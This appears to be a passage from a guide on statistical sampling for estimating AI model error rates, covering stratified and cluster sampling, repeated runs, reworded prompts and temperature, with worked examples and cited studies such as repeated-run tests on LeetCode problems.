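*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) describes two errors by GPT-5. The model said that Montreal is further north than London, and that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris would go south. Both errors might belong to a group in which the model takes colder places to be further north. In the paper's method, a program picks examples, a person confirms whether each one belongs to the group, and the program uses the answers to learn which other examples belong.

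They tested this on online comments from a toxic-language data set, using the internal representations of Llama 3.1. The program learned most when the person labelled the comments it had classified with the least confidence. For comments marked "disagree", its best version classified membership correctly 85.8% of the time after a person had labelled 250 of 12,504 examples. Groups defined by identity, such as comments about women or Christians, were easier to learn.

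These results are about group membership, not error rates, and people had defined the groups in advance. They suggest that a reviewer who has noticed a pattern of failures could sort a whole log by that pattern with a few hundred labels. Her program would have to use only the input and output, whereas the formal method also gives the program the correct label, which she doesn't have until she has checked the output.

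A group found by searching for failures will usually look worse than it is. Suppose a model fails 5% of the time on everything, and a reviewer sorts 200 checked outputs into 20 groups of ten. By chance, the group with the most errors will have an observed error rate of about 21% on average. If she searched hundreds of overlapping groups by language, length and customer, she would probably find one that looked even worse.

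She therefore has to measure the group's error rate again on outputs she didn't use in the search, as Zeng and colleagues did in *EvalTree*. If she draws ten new outputs from the group in the example above, she will find an error rate of 5% on average, the same as for any other group.

She can still use a group she found in one sample as a stratum for a new sample without introducing bias, even if the group is a fluke. At worst she wastes some checks. But she shouldn't use it to re-analyse the sample in which she found it. With enough conditions, she could define a group that contains all ten wrong outputs in her sample and no correct ones. If that group made up only 3% of the log, weighting would wrongly change her estimate from 5% to 3%, with a misleading standard error of zero because the sampled outputs in each group would be either all wrong or all correct.

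### When strata help little

**Unknown types.** If the reviewer can identify only one of the two hard types, the other stays mixed in with the easy ones. Proportional allocation then gives a standard error of 1.43 points and Neyman allocation 1.34, compared with 1.29 and 0.98 when she knows every type. Stratifying helps less with types that haven't appeared yet, because she can't create strata for inputs the model has never received. If next year's inputs come from a large stock of possible types, her standard error for future work falls only from 3.1 points to 3.0 with proportional allocation and 2.9 with Neyman allocation.

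**Very rare errors.** Suppose she counts only dangerous errors, and each type produces them at a fiftieth of its original error rate, for an overall rate of 0.1%. Proportional allocation would then save less than 1% of the checks. Neyman allocation would halve the variance, but its standard error of 0.15 percentage points would still be larger than the error rate. With about 83 of her 200 checks on the hard types, she would find no errors about half the time, compared with four times in five with a simple random sample. So she would be more likely to discover that dangerous errors exist, but she still couldn't measure their rate with 200 checks.

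Using too many strata can increase the error. Outputs within finer strata are more alike, but each stratum gets fewer checks. Liu, Zou and colleagues split one data set into 40 strata with only 100 labels available, so 30 of the strata got two each. The error was smaller when they used half as many score bands per task group. A minimum of two labels per stratum can force the allocation away from the true proportions, and two outputs are too few to estimate a variance well. Liu, Liu and colleagues also did slightly better with five strata than with eight, but the difference may be noise. In one of their simulations, their method seemed to beat the theoretical optimum, which must be mostly chance.

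**Strata unrelated to error.** If she stratifies by something unrelated to the model's errors, such as the last digit of an invoice number, proportional allocation gives the same standard error as a simple random sample, 1.54 points. Checking equal numbers from strata of unequal size can increase the standard error. Suppose 90% of the log is in English and 10% in French, the model does equally well in both, and she checks 100 outputs in each language. Her standard error for the whole log rises to 1.97 points. She may still want 100 French outputs if she has to report a separate rate for French, but her estimate of the overall rate will be less precise.

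### Weighting after the fact

A reviewer who has checked a simple random sample can still recover some precision if she later learns the type of each output and each type's share of the log. She calculates the error rate for each type in her sample and weights it by that type's share of the log, as she would with a stratified sample. Statisticians call this post-stratification.

Suppose her 200 outputs include 28 from the hard types instead of 20. Her raw error rate will be about 6.6%. When she gives the hard types their correct weight of 10%, the estimate returns to about 5%. Over repeated draws, the standard error is 1.31 points if she combines the types into one hard and one easy group, and 1.36 if she weights all 20 types separately. Proportional allocation would have given 1.29, so she loses little precision by weighting after sampling. Weighting the types separately does slightly worse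 because the number of outputs per type varies, and a type with only four or five outputs gets the same weight as one with 15.

She can't get Neyman's 0.98 points this way, because she can no longer choose to check more of the hard outputs. She must also choose the groups without looking at which outputs had errors, or she will run into the problem with discovered groups.

If she has an automatic prediction for every output instead of a list of types, she can use the difference estimator. In tests by Fogliato and colleagues, this estimator with a simple random sample was about as precise as proportional stratified sampling, as long as they had adjusted the predictions to match measured accuracy. Without that adjustment, it was sometimes much worse than a plain average.

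However, weighting can't correct a sample of four whole batches. Those batches contain at most four of the 20 types, so the reviewer has no error rate for at least 16 types.

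## When is it worth checking outputs in clusters, or running an input again?

The calculations so far treated every check as equal work, but the first output from a batch often takes much longer to check than the next. A reviewer checking a batch of scanned forms may first have to find the originals and read the rules for that type of form, and then each form takes a minute or two. Similarly, someone has to write each new test problem and verify its answer, while running a model on an old problem again takes little work. The UN Statistics Division's *Household Sample Surveys in Developing and Transition Countries* describes the same trade-off in household surveys, where clustering reduces costs and increases variances.

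In one-stage cluster sampling, the reviewer picks batches at random and checks every output in them, as with the four whole batches in earlier sections. In two-stage sampling, she picks batches at random and then checks a random sample of outputs from each. If the batches are the same size and she checks the same number of outputs in each, the sampled error rate is still right on average.

### How many outputs from each batch?

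Suppose the reviewer has time for 300 units of work, where one unit is the time it takes to check one output, and opening a batch takes 10 units. If she checks *m* outputs per batch, each batch takes her 10 + *m* units.

| Outputs per batch | Batches | Outputs checked | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 27 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 15 | 150 | 3.4 |
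| 20 | 10 | 200 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 5 | 250 | 5.5 |

Checking 250 outputs from five batches costs the same as checking 100 outputs from 20 batches, but gives a much less precise estimate. (These figures ignore the fact that the log has only 200 batches, which makes them very slightly too high.)

To find the best *m* in general, let *c*₁ be the cost of opening a batch, *c*₂ the cost of one check, *B* the between-cluster variance and *V* the within-cluster variance. With *k* batches, the estimate has variance (*B* + *V*/*m*)/*k* and costs *k*(*c*₁ + *mc*₂). Multiplying the two removes *k*:

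(*B* + *V*/*m*)(*c*₁ + *mc*₂) = *Bc*₁ + *Vc*₂ + *Bc*₂*m* + *Vc*₁/*m*.

For a fixed budget, the best *m* makes this product as small as possible. Only the last two terms depend on *m*. One grows with *m* and the other shrinks, and because multiplying them together always gives the same number, their sum is smallest when they are equal. That happens at

*m* = √[(*c*₁/*c*₂) × *V*/*B*] = √[(*c*₁/*c*₂) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

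In the example this is √(10 × 0.697/0.303), or about 4.8, so she should check five outputs per batch. The budget doesn't appear in the formula, so if she had twice as much time, she should open twice as many batches and still check five outputs in each.

She doesn't need an accurate value of ρ to use the formula. If she wrongly assumed ρ was 0.1, she would check nine or ten outputs per batch, and her standard error would be 3.4 points instead of 3.2. If she assumed it was 0.6, she would check three per batch, and her standard error would be 3.3 points.

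Checking whole batches of 50 would be the best plan only if opening a batch took as much effort as about 1,100 checks. If opening a new batch takes less effort than about 0.9 of a check, a second output from the same batch isn't worth checking. A reviewer whose software can display any output immediately therefore has no reason to cluster her sample.

When opening a batch is expensive, a simple random sample can be inefficient. Her 200 outputs drawn one by one would come from about 127 different batches and cost about 1,470 units. At the same cost, she could open 98 batches and check five outputs in each. Her standard error for last month would be about 1.2 points instead of 1.5, partly because she would have opened nearly half the batches in the log.

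The formula accounts only for variance, and there are two other reasons to open more batches than it gives. A sample of five batches contains no hard batch about 59% of the time, compared with 11% for 20 batches and 6% for 25. The clustered standard error is also more reliable with more clusters. If she is unsure between two and five outputs per batch, two is the safer choice, since she loses only 0.3 points of precision.

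Batches of unequal size raise another question, which is how to pick them. *Optimal two-stage sampling* designs differ in whether large clusters get a higher chance of selection, and *Optimal two-stage sampling for mean estimation in multilevel populations* recommends giving each cluster a chance proportional to its size. In the earlier variant with 140 outputs in each hard batch and 40 in each easy one, the hard batches hold 28% of all outputs, so she would pick a hard batch 28% of the time. If she then checked the same number of outputs in every batch she picked, her estimate would average

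0.28 × 41% + 0.72 × 1% = 12.2%,

which is the true rate. If she gave every batch the same chance and still took a plain average, she would get 5%.

### Running the same input again

Repeated runs of one input are an extreme kind of cluster, because the outputs differ only because of randomness in each run. They can't improve an estimate of last month's error rate, since a rerun produces a new output and doesn't change the one the company already sent. Reruns help only when the goal is to estimate how the model tends to perform on these inputs or similar ones.

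New inputs help more than reruns in estimating the error rate on other inputs of the same kind. If the reviewer runs 200 random inputs once each, her standard error is 1.5 points. Running each input five times would lower it to 1.0, but no number of reruns could bring it below 0.85, because she would still have only 200 inputs. Running 1,000 different inputs once each would lower it to 0.7.

As with extra checks in the same batches, even unlimited runs of each input can reduce the standard error only to √ρ times its single-run value, where ρ now measures how alike two runs of the same input are. If ρ is close to 1, reruns barely reduce the standard error.

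Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this for 16 models on recent programming problems from the website LeetCode. They ran each model on 100 problems, five times per problem with each of two prompts, and submitted every program to the site's automatic judge. Dropping one problem with missing responses left 99 problems and 15,840 results. They excluded two models from the medians below because those models' settings were inconsistent or outside the researchers' control.

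With the more detailed prompt, the median ρ was 0.744, and values ranged from 0.59 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.95 for Qwen-Turbo. On average, the models either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. At these values of ρ, repeating the same problems would have narrowed the interval by at most 14% for the median model and 23% for Gemini 3 Flash. Doubling the number of problems would have narrowed it by 29%.

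Zhou and colleagues also show that treating all 495 results for a model as independent gives a confidence interval of the wrong width. This pooled interval is too narrow for predicting performance on new problems, where the correct interval was a median of 2.05 times as wide. It is too wide for measuring performance on these particular 99 problems, where it was a median of 1.96 times as wide as the correct interval. GPT-4.1, for example, passed 59.6% of its runs. Its pooled interval was 8.6 percentage points wide, but it should have been 18.2 points for new problems or 4.1 for the fixed set.

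Both errors follow from ρ. The design effect for five runs per problem is 1 + 4 × 0.744, or about 4, so the pooled interval is half as wide as it should be for new problems. For the fixed set, differences between problems add no uncertainty, because the problems aren't treated as a sample of others. The only uncertainty comes from variation between runs of the same problem, which accounts for 1 − ρ, or about a quarter, of the variance in the results. The pooled interval also includes the other three quarters, which makes it twice as wide as it should be.

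Both factors are about two only by coincidence. With five runs and the invented example's ρ of 0.30, the pooled interval would be 1.5 times too narrow for new inputs and 1.2 times too wide for the fixed set.

The wider intervals left most of the ranking unsettled. When Zhou and colleagues ranked the models by score and compared each with the next, the difference was statistically significant for only three of the 15 pairs, even though they compared the models' results problem by problem.

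### When does a second run pay?

Zhou and colleagues derive the same formula for the number of runs per problem as for batches, treating each problem as a cluster. On their data, the best number of runs is about 0.53 times the square root of the cost of a new problem divided by the cost of one run. Five runs per problem would be right if a new verified problem cost as much as 88 runs.

They say that repetition becomes worthwhile when a problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run, the point at which the formula gives one run per problem. But the number of runs must be whole, and comparing one run directly with two shows that the second is worthwhile only when a problem costs more than about seven times as much as a run.

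The exact number of runs per problem matters little if problems are expensive. If each problem cost ten times as much as assumed, the best design would use about 16 runs per problem, but stopping at five would widen the interval by only 1.3%. If each cost a tenth as much as assumed, five runs would widen it by 9%, because the money would be better spent on new problems.

These results come from one kind of task and one set of problems. Many of the problems were either very easy or very hard for a given model, which makes ρ high. Repeating runs would help more on a test with more problems of medium difficulty. Some programs failed because they ran out of time, and the judge's timing can vary between submissions of the same program, which makes ρ look slightly lower than it is. Zhou and colleagues warn against applying their medians to any single model.

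### Ten thousand runs of one problem

*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) covers a much more extreme case. It reanalyses published logs in which two Llama 3 models attempted each maths problem 10,000 times. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and the harder MATH benchmark, ρ was between 0.41 and 0.61. For estimating a model's average score on such problems, 10,000 runs of one problem gave about as much information as two independent results. With 100 problems, a log of a million runs would give about as much as 200.

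That doesn't mean the runs influenced one another. Bay and Yearick checked this with another log, in which a small Llama model answered 500 maths problems 256 times in each of five sessions. Once they allowed for the difficulty of each problem, the correlation between runs was about 0.0007. The runs behaved as if each problem had its own fixed chance of a wrong answer, unaffected by the other runs.

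The 10,000 runs therefore count as 10,000 independent results for estimating the failure rate on that one problem, but as only about two for estimating the average failure rate over all problems of that kind.

Bay and Yearick suggest running each problem about 1/ρ times, or roughly twice, and spending the rest of the budget on more problems. Their rule leaves out the cost of a new problem. With a ρ of 0.5, the cost formula gives two runs only if a new problem costs four times as much as a run. If new problems are free, it's best to run each one once.

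Repeated runs can also improve the answer if a system returns the most common one. In the log with 500 problems, the small model was right on about 27% of single runs, while the most common of its 256 answers was right on 45% of the problems. Nearly all of that gain came within about the first 64 runs. At least one of the 256 answers was right on 88% of the problems. Voting helped because wrong answers often differed from one another, so the right answer could be the most common even when most runs were wrong. A company that uses such a vote needs to check the voted answers, because the error rate of single runs doesn't measure the error rate of the vote.

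Averaging helps much less when a model's answers err in the same direction. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) studied 2.5 million answers that fifteen open-weight models gave to 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. The researchers measured each error in powers of ten, so an answer ten times too large had an error of 1.

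The median ρ was 0.906, so 30 answers from one model carried about as much information as 1.1 independent ones. Averaging 30 answers reduced the typical error by a median of only 1.7%. The models all tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, but this explained only about a sixth of the error that a model repeated on each question.

This ρ describes the size and direction of numerical errors, so it isn't directly comparable with the values for answers marked right or wrong. The models were also fairly small, and none used extended reasoning. On a different set of 15 questions, about the number of objects in a container, ρ was lower and one model's error fell by 21.7%. Running an input again is more useful when a model's answers to the same question differ, provided the errors fall on both sides of the truth.

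### Is it better to reword the input?

Users rarely send the same text twice. They make typos, add spaces and phrase requests differently, so a reviewer might learn more from trying five wordings of a question than from running one wording five times.

If the target is the average over the wordings that people use, running five wordings of a question once each is in theory better than running one wording five times. Results vary between questions, between wordings of the same question, and between runs of the same wording. Five runs of one wording average out only the random variation between runs, while five wordings also average out the effect of the wording. Neither approach reduces the variation between questions, so five new questions would be better still if they took no more effort.

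In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) measured how much a question's wording affects a model's results. They altered questions from eight published tests without changing the correct answers, for example by adding typos, extra spaces or quotation marks, or by having another model paraphrase the question. They then split the variance in each model's results into the part due to differences between questions and the part due to different versions of the same question.

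Differences between versions of the same question accounted for about half the variance in most of the open-weight models, and for more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. If the other half of the variance lies between questions, ρ among versions of a question is about 0.5. Using five versions of each question would then narrow the interval by about 23%, compared with only about 11% for five reruns at the median ρ that Zhou and colleagues found. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and tests.

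Random variation between runs may make rewording look more effective than it is. Romanou and colleagues ran each version once, so they couldn't separate the effect of the wording from that variation. They say their figures are an upper bound on the effect of wording when the model picks its words at random.

Some changes also made models consistently worse. Averaged over six multiple-choice tests, the most harmful change to words or spacing lowered each model's accuracy by between six and ten percentage points. The most harmful padding around the prompt lowered accuracy by about 22 points for Llama 3.1 8B and by less than one point for GPT-5. Paraphrasing had little effect on most models, though it reduced GPT-5's accuracy by nearly six points.

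A reviewer who adds a typo to every question estimates the error rate for questions with typos, however many she checks. To estimate the rate for ordinary use, she needs wordings in roughly the proportions users send them. Real requests from the log are a better source than artificial changes. Paraphrases by another model may be easier to understand than what people write, as Romanou and colleagues acknowledge.

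### What repeated runs are good for

Repeated runs are the right choice when a particular input matters in itself. Suppose a company uses one prompt to answer every customer who asks for a refund, and the model gives a wrong answer 5% of the time. The chance of seeing at least one wrong answer is 5% with one run, 14% with three, 64% with 20 and 95% with 59. Checking other prompts wouldn't help the company find this fault.

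The same applies to a fixed set of inputs. If the 200 inputs in the invented example were the only ones the model would ever receive, running each one once would estimate the model's average failure probability with a standard error of 1.3 points. Five runs of each would reduce that to 0.6 points, and further runs would keep reducing it towards zero.

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* argues for repeating prompts in safety tests, because a model may refuse a harmful request several times and then comply. The paper concludes that tests with three runs or fewer systematically underestimate the failure rate. Such tests do underestimate the share of prompts that can fail at all, since a prompt that fails one time in 50 will usually look safe after three runs. But they can't systematically underestimate the average failure rate if the runs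 are independent, as the paper assumes, because an estimate from one run per prompt is correct on average, just as an estimate from 100 runs is.

Repeated runs can also be used to estimate ρ. A single run of each problem is enough for a valid interval for new problems, but it can't separate differences in difficulty from random variation between runs. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs are usually enough to do so. They estimated ρ from that many runs on half the problems and compared the result with the other half. The typical error was about 0.1, only slightly more than the 0.08 they got with all five runs, because most of the error came from differences between the two sets of problems.

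Their models failed often, which makes ρ easier to estimate. When only 5% of outputs are wrong, most reruns would repeat a correct answer and reveal little. The reviewer can save time by rerunning only the inputs that failed. If she finds ten errors in a simple random sample of 200 and runs those ten inputs ten more times each, about 34% of the new outputs will be wrong. Since 5% would be wrong if all inputs were equally hard, her estimate is

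ρ = (0.34 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.30.

With 100 extra checks, the estimate of ρ for repeated runs of one input has a standard error of about 0.07. The ρ for batches will often be lower.

### How temperature changes the result

Temperature controls how much randomness a model uses when it picks its words. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely word, so repeated runs tend to give the same answer and ρ is close to 1. At higher temperatures the runs differ more and ρ usually falls. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3. They didn't test whether repetition would help as little at 0.6 to 1.0, the range often used in studies of repeated attempts at programming problems.

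In the invented example, suppose that lowering the temperature made the model either always right or always wrong on each input, and that it still failed on 5% of inputs. Then ρ would be 1, and running the 200 inputs again would leave the standard error at 1.5 points.

Raising the temperature to make reruns more informative can also change the error rate. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps*, one small model gave unsafe or otherwise unacceptable responses to a set of safety prompts 5.5% of the time at temperature 0 and 7.6% at temperature 1. A reviewer therefore needs to run the model at the temperature that customers will get. Even at temperature 0, some prompts failed on only some of their runs, so this setting doesn't guarantee identical answers.

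More variety doesn't necessarily make an average more accurate. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 for four models, the spread of answers to the same question more than quadrupled, but the error of an average of ten answers changed by about 1% at most. The answers were still centred on nearly the same wrong value.

### Combining strata and clusters

If the log records each batch's type, the reviewer can use types as strata and batches as clusters in the same design. With the same budget of 300 units, she picks one of the ten batches of each type at random and checks five random outputs from it. She still opens 20 batches and checks 100 outputs, as in the best plan in the earlier table, but her standard error falls from 3.2 points to 1.8 because every sample now includes two hard batches, one of each hard type.

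The gain is this large because, in the example, batches of the same type are equally hard. In a real log, some batches of Dutch letters would be harder than others. If half of the between-batch variance lay within types, the standard error would be 2.6 points, and the best number of outputs per batch would rise from five to about seven, because stratifying would remove some of the differences between batches that make it worthwhile to open more of them.

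With only one batch from each type, she can't measure how much batches of the same type differ. She could pair types that she expects to have similar error rates and calculate the standard error as if each pair were one stratum. This usually overestimates the standard error somewhat. With twice the budget, she could open two batches of each type and measure that variation directly.

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps* also combines strata with clusters in its safety tests. The tests cover about 45 categories of risk, with five prompts in each, and run every prompt between 20 and 100 times, depending on the temperature. This is a good way to find prompts that fail only occasionally, but it gives a poor estimate of the failure rate for a whole category. If ρ within a category were 0.7, 100 runs of each of its five prompts would provide as much information as about seven independent responses. Five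 runs of each of 100 different prompts would also produce 500 responses, but they would be equivalent to about 130 independent ones.
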